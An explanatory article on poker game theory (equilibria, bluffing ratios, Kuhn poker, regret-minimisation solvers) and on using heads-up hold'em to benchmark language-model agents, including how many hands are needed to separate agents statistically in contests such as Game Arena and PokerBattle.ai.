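# Poker and other adversarial games as tests of AI agents

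## What does a reader need to know about poker and game theory?

Researchers have long used games to measure artificial intelligence, because games have fixed rules and scores that don't depend on anyone's judgment. Poker differs from chess and Go, where both players see the whole position, because each player holds private cards and has to act without knowing what the opponent holds. Games like poker are called hidden-information games, or "imperfect-information games" in much of the technical literature. Developers now use them to test AI agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The agents play one another, or a strong specialist program, and are ranked by their winnings. The usual game is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, which has two players ("heads-up") and lets them bet any amount up to all of their chips ("no-limit").

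The game theory behind these tests comes partly from the study of poker. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Émile Borel and John von Neumann, two founders of game theory, did some of their early work in search of a mathematical reason for bluffing.

### One hand, from blinds to showdown

A hand is one complete deal, from the first cards to the award of the pot. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-player version of poker that computer competitions made standard. Both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, regardless of earlier results. One must put 50 chips into the pot, the small blind, and the other 100, the big blind. Each player then receives two private cards, called hole cards. The players swap blinds after each hand.

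The small blind acts first and can fold (give up the hand and the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise (increase the bet). A raise must be at least as large as the bet or raise before it. Betting continues until one player folds or both have put in the same amount. Three shared cards then go face up on the table (the flop), and a second round of betting follows. A fourth shared card (the turn) and a fifth (the river) each bring another round. In these later rounds the big blind acts first, so the small blind has the advantage of seeing the opponent's move before choosing. A player who faces no bet may check (pass without betting). If nobody has folded by the end, both players show their cards, and the player who can make the best five-card hand from their two hole cards and the five shared cards wins the pot.

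In an example from Provost and colleagues, the small blind raises to 200, the big blind raises again to 800, and the small blind calls, so the pot holds 1,600 chips. On the flop the big blind checks, the small blind bets 1,600, and the big blind calls, which brings the pot to 4,800. Both players check on the turn and the river, and the player with the better hand makes a profit of 2,400 chips, or 24 big blinds. If the big blind had folded on the flop, the small blind would have made 800 chips with any two cards, without showing them.

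### How a result becomes a win rate

Poker players state results in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). If the big blind is 100 chips, an agent that wins 25,000 chips over 5,000 hands has won 250 big blinds, or 5 bb/100. Academic papers often use thousandths of a big blind per hand instead (mbb/hand, sometimes written mbb/g, where g stands for game). One bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand, so the same agent wins 50 mbb/hand.

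Provost and colleagues put the win rate of strong professionals at about 5 bb/100. A player who folds every hand to an opponent who always raises loses 50 chips in one seat and 100 in the other, or 75 bb/100 on average. When both players bet everything in a single hand, the winner gains 200 big blinds, forty times what the professional expects to earn in 100 hands, so luck dominates any short match.

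### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a strategy specifies the probability of each action in every situation the player can distinguish. A poker player who holds two kings and faces a raise is in the same situation whether the opponent holds aces or nothing, because the player can't see the opponent's cards. A set of cases that a player can't tell apart is called an information set. A pure strategy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a mixed strategy chooses at random between actions with set probabilities.

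A game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins, the other loses. Heads-up poker is zero-sum as long as no casino takes a fee from the pot.

Rock-paper-scissors can illustrate the remaining ideas. Neller and Lanctot (2013) use it to teach the subject in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. Suppose that a player gains one point for a win and loses one for a loss, and that the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Always playing paper gains an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a game, while always playing rock breaks even and always playing scissors loses points on average. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that wins most against this particular opponent. It is risky against anyone else, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every time.

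A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each gesture with probability one third. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium, and in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium gives a player the same average result, called the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in such a game averages at least that value against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. In heads-up (two-player) poker, the players alternate seats, so any advantage of one seat cancels out and an equilibrium player cannot lose on average.

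The guarantee covers only the worst case. Against the opponent who plays too much rock, the equilibrium mixture earns nothing on average, while always playing paper earns 0.1 a game. Breaking even against an equilibrium player is also weak evidence of skill, because someone who always plays rock does the same.

A strategy's exploitability is how much less it gets against its best response than an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to get. The 40-30-30 player has an exploitability of 0.1 points a game, the player who always chooses paper has an exploitability of 1, and an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Researchers use exploitability as a measure of robustness because it doesn't depend on which opponent the strategy actually faces.

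### Why a good player has to bluff

*The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, analyses a simple model in which bluffing follows from arithmetic rather than psychology.

Suppose that all five shared cards are on the table and the pot holds 100 chips. One player, the bettor, was hoping for a flush (five cards of one suit). The opponent has a middling hand, which loses to the flush but beats anything else the bettor could hold. The opponent doesn't know whether the bettor has the flush, but both players know that the chance is one in four. The bettor can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet 100 chips. If the bettor bets, the opponent can call or fold. With the flush, the bettor should bet, because betting never wins less than checking. It is less clear what the bettor should do without the flush.

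Take the opponent's side first, and let *c* be the probability of a call. A bettor who has missed the flush gets nothing by checking. A bluff wins the 100 chips in the pot if the opponent folds and loses the 100-chip bet if the opponent calls, so on average it earns

100(1 − *c*) − 100*c*.

If the bluff's expected profit is above zero, the bettor should bluff every time, but then the opponent would do better to call every time. If it is below zero, the bettor should never bluff, but then the opponent would do better to fold every time. Play is stable only when the expected profit is exactly zero, so the opponent should call half the time (*c* = 1/2).

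The bettor's side works the same way. Let *q* be the share of bets that are bluffs. By folding, the opponent gets nothing. A call wins 200 chips against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 100 against a flush. The opponent has no reason to prefer either when

200*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 0,

which gives *q* = 1/3. One third of the bets should be bluffs.

There should be one bluff for every two bets with a flush. Flushes come in a quarter of all deals, so bluffs should come in an eighth. That means bluffing with one sixth of the hands without a flush, not one third. The abstract of *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, an article in *Management Science*, gives the same one in six for this case and the same rule of calling half the time.

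The payoffs show the benefit of the mixture. Each entry is the bettor's average gain in chips per deal, counted from just before the bet.

| Bettor without the flush | Opponent always folds to a bet | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 25 | 50 |
| Bluffs one time in six | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Always bluffs | 100 | −25 |

A player who never bluffs can count on only 25 chips, because an observant opponent will stop calling when that player bets. A player who always bluffs can lose 25. The mixture earns 37.5 whatever the opponent does. The bluffs break even, and the extra profit comes from the flushes, which the opponent now has to call half the time.

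For other bet sizes, the opponent should call with probability pot/(pot + bet), and the share of bluffs among the bets should be bet/(pot + 2 × bet). If the bet is half the pot, the opponent should call two thirds of the time, and a quarter of the bets should be bluffs. If the bettor holds the winning hand at least two thirds of the time, however, there are too few bad hands to bluff with, and the opponent should fold to every pot-sized bet. The figures of one third and one half are exact for the model but only a good guide to the real game. Ferguson and Ferguson point out that two players would hardly ever agree on the exact chance of a winning hand, and that the opponent's own cards give information about it.

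### Kuhn poker

The smallest well-known game with these properties is Kuhn poker, named after the mathematician Harold Kuhn. The pack has three cards, which can be numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player may bet one chip or pass. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a pass, the second player may also bet or pass, and if the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. If neither player folds, the hand goes to a showdown and the higher card wins.

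Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, worked out every optimal strategy. The second player has only one, which is to always bet or call with the 3, bluff with the 1 a third of the time after a pass, and call a bet with the 2 a third of the time. The first player has many, and most of them include bluffing with the 1 and passing with the 3 to set a trap. The value of the game to the first player is −1/18 of a chip per deal, which means the first player loses slightly on average when both sides play optimally. Kuhn thought the likely reason was that the first player is forced to take the initiative.

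The formulas for bluffing hold here too. A bet of one chip into a pot of two is a half-pot bet, so by the formula a quarter of bets should be bluffs. The second player bets every 3 and a third of the 1s, which gives that proportion.

Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, few enough to solve by hand. Researchers still use it to test language models, because they can compare every decision with a known correct answer. Leduc hold'em, a slightly larger game, has six cards, two betting rounds and 288 information sets, but Bowling and colleagues count more than 10^86 pure strategies in it. Heads-up limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 3 × 10^14 information sets. The no-limit game is far larger because players choose how much to bet.

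### Solvers

A solver is a program that computes an approximate Nash equilibrium for poker, usually by counterfactual regret minimisation. The regret for an action is how much more a player would have earned by choosing it. In Neller and Lanctot's example, a player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next game, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far, which gives 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors. If the player chooses scissors and loses to rock, the new regrets are 1 for rock and 2 for paper. The totals for rock, paper and scissors become 1, 3 and 2, so the probabilities become 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. A solver runs this procedure for both players at once, over very many rounds of self-play.

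The strategy in any single round fluctuates wildly and is no use by itself, but the average over all rounds approaches equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T* after *T* rounds, according to *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026), so four times as many rounds halve the guaranteed limit on the error.

Poker is more complicated because a hand contains many decisions. The method keeps a separate tally of regret for each action in each information set, so it doesn't have to list whole strategies, which are too numerous even in Leduc. It weights each regret by the chance that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to that situation if the player had been trying to reach it. The word "counterfactual" in the method's name refers to this assumption about the player. In small games the result is almost exact. No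 computer can go through all of no-limit hold'em this way, so solvers for the full game either work on a simplified version, with fewer bet sizes and similar hands grouped together, or compute a strategy for the current situation during play. Poker players call the resulting style "GTO", for "game-theory optimal".

### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act and sends back the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes agents as working over many turns, calling tools and adapting to intermediate results. For games, *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) defines the agent as a model together with a fixed interface, which includes the prompts, the code that reads the model's chosen action, and the set-up that runs the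 model. Everything around the model is commonly called the harness.

Provost and colleagues use a simple harness that first instructs the model to act as an expert player whose only aim is to maximise its expected winnings against a solver. At each decision, the model receives a written description of the hand: its own cards, the shared cards (a flop might be written "AhKd3c", for the ace of hearts, king of diamonds and three of clubs), the chips in the pot and in front of each player, all the bets so far, and the legal actions with the smallest and largest bet allowed. The model replies in a fixed format with a sentence or two of reasoning, a letter for the action and, for a bet or raise, an amount. The harness passes the action to the game and then sends the model the next decision.

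This harness provides no odds calculator and describes only the current hand. The same model could play quite differently in a harness that added a calculator or notes on how the opponent played in earlier hands.

The strategy of a language model agent is how often it would choose each action if it met each situation many times, and nobody writes this down in advance. These frequencies depend partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At temperature zero, the model normally gives the same reply to the same text, so in a given situation it either always bluffs or never does. This is a pure strategy, even if the model's written reasoning includes a plan to bluff a third of the time.

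## Why test AI agents with hidden-information games?

Most tests of language models are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, which become less useful over time. Models learn from huge amounts of internet text, so a correct answer may come from memory. Once the best models get almost everything right, their scores are too close to show which is better. Human judges can compare models on new questions instead, but the result then depends on the judges' taste. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives these reasons for Game Arena, which Google launched in August 2025 on Kaggle, its data-science competition website. In Game Arena, language models play strategic games against one another through harnesses that anyone can inspect.

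Google's Game Arena started with chess. In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of heads-up no-limit hold'em and Werewolf, a conversation game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, also wants to use games as a sandbox for safety research, where developers can watch how agents behave before their actions have real consequences. There are several separate arguments for testing agents with such games, and some are much stronger than others.

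### The score needs no judge

Google argues that games give "a clear, unambiguous signal of success". In poker, that signal is the number of chips an agent wins or loses, so nobody has to judge whether each bluff or fold was a good decision.

Ranking agents requires more choices than scoring a single hand. For *Poker Agent* (2025), Vals AI, a company that tests language models, had 17 of them play 20,000 hands at ten-player tables. It divided the hands into games of 100 and fed the finishing order into TrueSkill, a rating system from Microsoft. A model that usually finishes slightly ahead but occasionally loses everything can do well on a rating like this and badly in big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100). Comparing results across games requires more choices, because each game has its own scale. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Lanctot (2026) reduces every result to which of two agents did better,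 and balances the games so that one with many matches can't dominate the ranking.

An objective score can also be badly wrong. Vals AI found that the model that finished first in one seating went out early in another, and that the same model's chip count varied widely between sets of shuffles.

### The test gets harder as the players improve

A set of questions has a top score of 100%, but a game gets harder as the opposing models improve, without anyone writing new questions. Google expects Game Arena to keep getting harder in this way.

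Performance in heads-up poker has a ceiling because nobody can beat an equilibrium strategy on average, and specialist programs are already close to it. Provost and colleagues test agents against one of these programs, GTO Wizard AI, which they report beat Slumbot, the champion program of 2018, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Google conceded at the launch that specialised engines would beat every leading language model. A ranking that contains only language models shows which of them is best, but even that model may play poorly. Matches against a strong, fixed opponent provide a standard for judging how well each model plays.

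Keeping a competition up to date also takes many matches. Ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and Google plays more than a hundred matches for each pair. Lanctot points out that results become outdated as models, prompts and game software change. The scheduler in Lanctot's system concentrates on pairs whose relative ranking is still uncertain, which cut the number of games played by about 62%.

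### Players must act without knowing everything

Chess has all the advantages described so far. The argument for poker is that chess lacks hidden information, an important feature of the real world. As Kelly writes, "Chess is a game of perfect information. The real world is not."

Computer scientists at the University of Alberta made this argument in *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998). A year earlier, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion by examining 200 million positions a second, and they wanted a game in which that kind of search wouldn't be enough. Financial trading, business negotiation and forecasting all involve incomplete knowledge, competitors, risk and unreliable information, and poker has each of these in some form.

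A poker player has to estimate the chance of being ahead from both the visible cards and what the opponent has done. In one published example, you hold the ace of diamonds and the queen of clubs, and the flop is the three of hearts, the four of clubs and the jack of hearts. The opponent could have any of 1,081 pairs of cards, of which 444 beat yours, 9 tie and 628 lose. Counting ties as half, you have a 58.5% chance of being ahead if all the pairs are equally likely. They aren't, because most players would have folded a jack and a four before the flop, and a player who raises now probably has a good hand.

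A poker player has to weigh the estimated chance of holding the best hand against the cost of calling and the size of the pot. With a 20% chance of holding the best hand, calling a final bet of $20 gains $4 on average if the pot holds $100 before the call and loses $4 if it holds $60. *The challenge of poker* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2002) adds that modelling the opponent is essential to playing well.

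People may need to study their opponents to play poker well. Solvers have shown that a program can do without this, at least with two players, because an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average against any opponent. An agent that does study its opponents can win more from weak ones, but good results alone don't show that it has studied them. Vals AI and Kelly both want to know whether models adapt to the other players. To find out, a tester could have the same agent play an opponent who never bluffs and then one who always does, and check whether it starts to call more often.

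### Nobody has seen the cards before

Benchmark designers worry about contamination, where test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. Vals AI calls poker "difficult-to-game" because it resists contamination. There are about 2.8 trillion ways to deal two players' hole cards and the five shared cards, and the opponent's choices multiply the possibilities, so no model can have memorised them all.

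A model that has learned published poker advice can play roughly as recommended with cards it has never been dealt. The 1,326 possible pairs of hole cards fall into only 169 types, because before the flop it doesn't matter which suits the cards are, only whether they match. Even in 1998, Billings and colleagues could draw on books that sorted these types into nine categories and recommended how to bet each one. Solver output offers much more guidance, and some of it is public. *POKERBENCH*, for example, contains 11,000 important poker situations and uses them to train models as well as to test them.

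Developers can also weaken a test by generating unlimited practice material for it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, describes how in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A model writes new puzzles like those in the test and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the hidden test puzzles are still new to the model but closely resemble ones it has practised. The foundation believes this happened to its own earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the standard numbering of the puzzles' colours in its reasoning, although the prompt neither gave the numbering nor named the test.

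Poker suits this kind of training even better because a computer can easily deal new hands and a solver can grade every decision. New hands prevent a model from repeating memorized answers, as it could with a published list of questions, but they may still pose a familiar problem.

### Skill can be bought

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objects to using any fixed game as a test of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it, and could have used them to learn other things. He argues that this inference fails for a machine, because its developers can give it the skill in other ways.

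Developers can make an agent better at a game by building in knowledge, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or by supplying more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores past situations with a good action for each, then handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one and copying its action. Given unlimited examples, this program could master any video game, but it would be helpless at anything else. Chollet calls its ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind "local generalisation". A poker agent that has trained on millions of hands needs little more than this to handle a new deal.

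Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it hasn't seen before. A score at a known game doesn't show how much experience the system had or how much knowledge its developers supplied.

The history of poker programs supports the objection. Bowling and colleagues essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, which makes their program practically unbeatable at that game, but its strategy is no use for chess, negotiation or even choosing a bet size in no-limit poker. In 1998, Billings and colleagues expected the insights researchers gained from building a strong program to apply elsewhere. Moufarek and Bolton (2026) claim in *From Atari to EVE Online* that this happened at Google DeepMind, whose protein-structure system AlphaFold built on its earlier work in games. That is evidence that the research was useful, but the programs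 that won the games still couldn't do anything else. Moufarek and Bolton themselves write that, given enough training, AI could master any game with a clear objective, whereas the real world has no scores or rule books.

Adding more games doesn't answer Chollet's objection if developers know the games in advance, because they can prepare for all of them. This applies to Game Arena and to the ten games in Lanctot's system, although Lanctot does at least rate which skills each game calls on. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposed drawing games at random from all those that a formal game-description language can express. Many would be trivial or impossible, but all reasonable agents would do equally well or badly at those, so the interesting games would decide the ranking. However, if the language can describe only a narrow range of games, the test will be narrow too.

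Chollet suggests that an independent tester write new variants of a known game, keep them secret from the developers, and measure how much experience an agent needs to master each one. The variants must differ enough that the best simple program for the original is no longer the best for them. The ARC Prize Foundation now uses entirely new games without instructions, so the player has to work out even the goal.

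*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the foundation's tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. An unfamiliar game can also be hard for reasons that have little to do with learning its rules, such as its format. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on the new games, which appear as grids of coloured cells. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of these games, which imitate the original logic as closely as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level. The two results aren't directly comparable, because some of the original puzzles are spatial and the text versions couldn't copy their logic exactly.

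### A model that nobody built for poker

Unlike a solver, a language model was built for other purposes. Nate Silver, a statistician and poker player, made this point in 2025 in *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, an article in his newsletter, Silver Bulletin. He accepts that computers already play better than people, but with tools designed for the game. A general model that found a good strategy by reading text and reasoning about it would be more impressive.

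Silver's own trial suggests that poker might reveal failures that separate questions don't. When Silver asked OpenAI's o3 to simulate a hand with eight players, it lost track of the chips and awarded the pot to the wrong players. It had trouble doing several things at once, but answered correctly when asked only which of two of the hands won. A reader of the newsletter objected that asking a model to invent a table of characters encourages it to tell a story, and that having it play would be fairer.

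The reply to Chollet is sound but limited. If a model plays poker well despite little practice, its skill must come from something more general than training on the game. Silver gave two reasons to think that models had little practice. The major laboratories probably weren't paying much attention to poker, whereas they might be "teaching to the test" for prestigious mathematics competitions. And most public writing on poker was mediocre, since the best teaching is in videos, private coaching and material behind paywalls.

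Both reasons are weaker now. Game Arena has made poker a public contest between the laboratories' models, and the company that runs it enters its own. Training has changed too. In reinforcement learning environments, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe these environments as central to how leading laboratories train their models, and cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. Games are an obvious source of such tasks. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models through self-play at tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game to improve their general reasoning.

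An outsider therefore can't assume that a particular model hasn't practised no-limit hold'em, though none of this proves that it has. Silver's argument holds for a model whose developers can show it had little poker training, and it gets weaker as the amount of training increases. Tools raise a similar problem because, as Silver notes, a developer could easily teach a model to consult a solver whenever poker comes up, and the score would then mostly measure the solver.

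### Three claims a poker score might support

A high score might show that an agent plays this game well, reasons well about strategy in general, or can withstand adversaries, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

The claim that an agent plays poker well needs the least evidence. The tester has to collect enough hands to rule out luck, choose opponents of known strength and report the harness, since the result depends on both the model and the harness. It doesn't matter how the agent acquired the skill. Chollet accepts task performance as a perfectly good measure when the task is the goal.

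Google makes a larger claim, that games are a "robust signal" of models' "general problem-solving intelligence". To support that, a tester would need to know what the model had trained on and to try it on games its developers hadn't prepared for. Kuhn poker allows a simple version of this test. With the usual one-chip bet, the second player should bluff with the lowest card a third of the time after a pass. With a half-chip bet, the player should bluff a fifth of the time. An agent that has memorised Kuhn's answer will keep bluffing a third of the time, while one that works the problem out will adjust. An agent that remembers the general formula will also adjust, which is why Chollet asks for bigger changes than this.

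The scores would also have to predict performance outside games. Psychologists call this validity and establish it statistically, by checking whether people who do well on a test also do well at other things. Chollet admits that nobody had done this for the original ARC puzzles either. Vals AI does not claim that its own test predicts performance elsewhere, and says the test is no substitute for evaluation on real professional tasks.

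Google suggests also reading the model's written reasoning, but a model can write good reasoning and still play badly. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* identifies a "knowing–doing" gap, in which models' actions don't match the reasoning they have just given.

Testing an agent's robustness requires an opponent who looks for weaknesses and has time to find them. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Chollet recounts that when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. Its matches against the best players had not revealed these weaknesses. A poker tournament between language models could miss similar flaws, because each model is trying to win its own hands and may never look for mistakes in the others' play that it can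 exploit repeatedly. The tester has to find the best response to the agent, or something close to it, and measure how much the agent loses against it.

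## How many hands does it take to tell two agents apart?

A tester has to rule out luck before claiming that one agent plays poker better than another. Doing so takes several hundred thousand hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em if the edge is 5 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), the win rate of a strong professional. A much larger edge can show within a few thousand hands.

### The sample-size rule

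The standard deviation measures how far a single result typically lies from the average. Suppose a player wins or loses 100 big blinds in one hand out of every hundred and breaks even in the others. The average result is zero, the average squared result is 100²/100 = 100, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 10 big blinds per hand. All of this variation comes from the rare big pots, which also account for much of the luck in real no-limit poker.

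The real figure is somewhat higher. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand over a million heads-up hands between a poker program and a copy of itself, with stacks of 100 big blinds. The figure was almost the same against a much stronger program.

Over many hands, good and bad luck partly cancel. If the luck in one hand doesn't affect the next, the standard deviation of a player's total winnings grows only with the square root of the number of hands, *N*. Dividing by *N* gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one:

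standard error = *s*/√*N*,

where *s* is the standard deviation per hand. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), a paper on scoring poker matches, uses this formula and estimates *s* from the results themselves. For a win rate in bb/100, the standard error is 100 times larger. If *s* is 13, it is 13 bb/100 after 10,000 hands and 1.3 bb/100 after a million.

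Researchers usually call a win rate statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because two equally good players would end up that far apart in only 5% of matches. A true edge of *d* bb/100 equals 1.96 standard errors when

*N* = (196*s*/*d*)².

For an edge of 5 bb/100, this gives about 260,000 hands if the standard deviation is 13 and about 154,000 if it is 10. Because the edge is squared, halving it quadruples the number of hands.

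Even then, the better player has only a 50% chance of a significant result, since the measured win rate falls below the true edge in half of all matches. A common target is an 80% chance, which statisticians call 80% power. The edge then has to equal 2.8 standard errors, so 280 replaces 196 in the formula and the number of hands roughly doubles. The table uses a standard deviation of 13.

| True edge (bb/100) | Hands for an even chance of a significant result | Hands for an 80% chance |
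|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1,040,000 | 2,120,000 |
| 5 | 260,000 | 530,000 |
| 10 | 65,000 | 132,000 |
| 20 | 16,000 | 33,000 |
| 50 | 2,600 | 5,300 |
| 100 | 650 | 1,300 |

The smallest numbers are rough, because the method assumes enough big pots for their luck to average out.

These numbers apply when the two agents play each other. If each plays a third opponent instead, the difference between their results includes the luck from both matches, so each agent needs twice as many hands.

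In shorter matches, the weaker player often finishes ahead. With an edge of 5 bb/100, the better player is behind about 39% of the time after 5,000 hands and about 11% after 100,000. When Provost and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, the model finished 29 bb/100 ahead in chips, but its win rate corrected for luck was −18 bb/100. Even a million hands leave some doubt. In Burch and colleagues' experiment, one of two identical programs beat the other by 1.9 bb/100.

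### Stacks, rebuys and knockouts

The standard deviation depends on how much a player can lose in one hand. If the player in the first example had 200 big blinds at stake instead of 100, the standard deviation would be 20 big blinds, and confirming the same edge would take four times as many hands.

The number of hands needed also depends on how the agents play. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of Google's poker contest, in which ten models played about 180,000 hands each with stacks of 100 big blinds. It gives a 95% confidence interval for each model, a range that would contain the true win rate in 95% of such experiments. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the most cautious of the ten, ran from −19 to −11 big blinds per 100 hands. The interval for Grok 4, which re-raised more than half the time when its opponent opened with a raise, ran from 15 to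 39. These widths imply standard deviations of about 9 and 26 big blinds per hand, even though the contest dealt every set of cards twice with the seats exchanged. Grok 4 would need about nine times as many hands as Gemini 3 Pro for an equally precise result.

Game Arena gives both players a fresh stack for every hand, which limits how much either can win or lose on each one. In a cash game, players carry their winnings into the next hand, and a player who goes broke can buy more chips (a rebuy). Two players who have both won can then play for far more than the original stack, and one pot can outweigh thousands of ordinary hands.

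Knockout formats also shrink the sample. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) ranked seven models on 1,000 hands, divided into 50 tournaments of 20 hands. Every model started each tournament with $1,000 in chips, and the big blind rose from $10 to $100, so a starting stack fell in value from 100 big blinds to ten. A few late hands could decide a tournament, so it makes more sense to treat the experiment as 50 results than as 1,000.

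Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average gain of $315 per tournament and a standard deviation of $715. The standard error is $715/√50, or about $101, so the average gain is about three standard errors above zero. Grok 4 came second with an average gain of $74, which could easily be luck because its standard error is $64. Singla and colleagues describe the middle four models as "statistically a tie".

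Players who go out early also play fewer hands, so the results of the weakest models can be the least precise. This happened in a hobby project that jazarwil presented to an online forum in *Watch LLMs play 21,000 hands of Poker*. The models had played 163 games, and one reader thought the results looked like a "random walk". Another recommended 50,000 to 200,000 hands, which by the formula is enough to detect an edge of 10 bb/100 but probably not one of 5.

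### PokerBattle.ai

In October 2025, nine language models played no-limit hold'em for play money in an online tournament called PokerBattle.ai. According to van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*, the models played at four nine-player tables at once, with blinds of $10 and $20. Each had a bankroll of $100,000 and bought in for $2,000, or 100 big blinds, with automatic top-ups when its stack ran low. After five days and 3,799 hands, OpenAI's o3 had won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 $33,641 and Grok 4 $28,796.

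The $3,050 between first and second place is about 153 big blinds, or 4 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). If the standard deviation was 10 big blinds per hand, the standard error was about 16 bb/100 for each model's result and about 23 bb/100 for the difference between two models. The lead was less than a fifth of the latter. Confirming a true difference of 4 bb/100 would take about 480,000 hands for each model.

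A standard deviation of 10 may be too high for tables with nine players, where people fold most of their hands. The poker website Odds Reference gives a range equivalent to 5.5 to 7.5 big blinds per hand for full tables. But van der Hoeven reports that the models tended to call or raise when uncertain, which makes pots bigger than usual. Even with a standard deviation of 5.5, o3's lead is only about a third of a standard error.

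A single pot could have changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro held a pair of queens against o3's pair of aces and put in 500 big blinds, or $10,000. Winning or losing that much changes a player's result by 13 bb/100 over the whole tournament, more than three times o3's lead over Claude.

The press mostly treated the final order as a measure of skill. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* says o3 won because it played "the most consistent game", based partly on its winning three of the five biggest pots, which could just as well be a sign of luck. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* concludes that language models are improving at reasoning under uncertainty, but a single tournament can't show improvement without an earlier one for comparison.

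The results do support some weaker conclusions. With a standard deviation of 10, o3's win rate of 48 bb/100 is about three standard errors above zero, so it was probably a winning player at these tables. Meta's Llama 4 lost its whole bankroll of 5,000 big blinds, which is far too much to be explained by bad cards.

Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who analysed the hands, thought 3,800 were too few for definitive conclusions but enough to identify patterns in how the models played. The statistics support this distinction, because how often a model enters a pot is a simple count without the huge swings of a chip total. If a model enters 60% of pots, the standard error of that figure after 3,799 hands is only 0.8 percentage points.

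### When a short match is enough

In *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), six models played one another in fifteen heads-up matches of 1,000 hands, so each model played 5,000 hands. GPT-5.2 won at 143 bb/100. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error after 5,000 hands is 18 bb/100, which puts the result almost eight standard errors above zero. A true edge that large would usually be detectable in a single 1,000-hand match, where the standard error is 41 bb/100.

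The real standard deviation was probably higher, because the players kept their winnings and rebought when they went broke. There were 368 rebuys, or one every 41 hands, and Ohanian's profit figures imply that each was for 100 big blinds. If every rebuy followed the loss of a full stack in one pot, those pots alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16. This estimate leaves out the all-in pots that the player at risk won and the larger pots that became possible as stacks grew.

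If we cautiously assume a standard deviation of 30, the standard error for 5,000 hands is 42 bb/100. GPT-5.2 is still more than three standard errors above zero, and DeepSeek's model, which came last with −318 bb/100, is more than seven below.

The order of the models in between is much less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came second and third, only 2.6 bb/100 apart. Even with a standard deviation of 13, each would need to play about two million hands to confirm a gap that small. Ohanian acknowledges the problem and proposes matches of 5,000 to 10,000 hands, but the standard error for each pair would still be at least 13 bb/100.

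The share of hands a model wins is a steadier number than its chip total, but it is a poor measure of how well the model plays. DeepSeek's model won 64% of its hands, more than any other, yet it lost the most chips because it rarely folded and lost heavily in the big pots.

Large differences between players may also explain why a study of people seems to contradict the sample-size rule. *Beyond Chance* (2015), which uses hundreds of millions of observations of online poker, concludes from simulations that skill outweighs chance after about 1,500 hands. Online players range from professionals to people who lose heavily, and even a short record can tell these two groups apart. But 1,500 hands would be little help in telling apart two players of nearly equal strength.

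### Two matches against professionals

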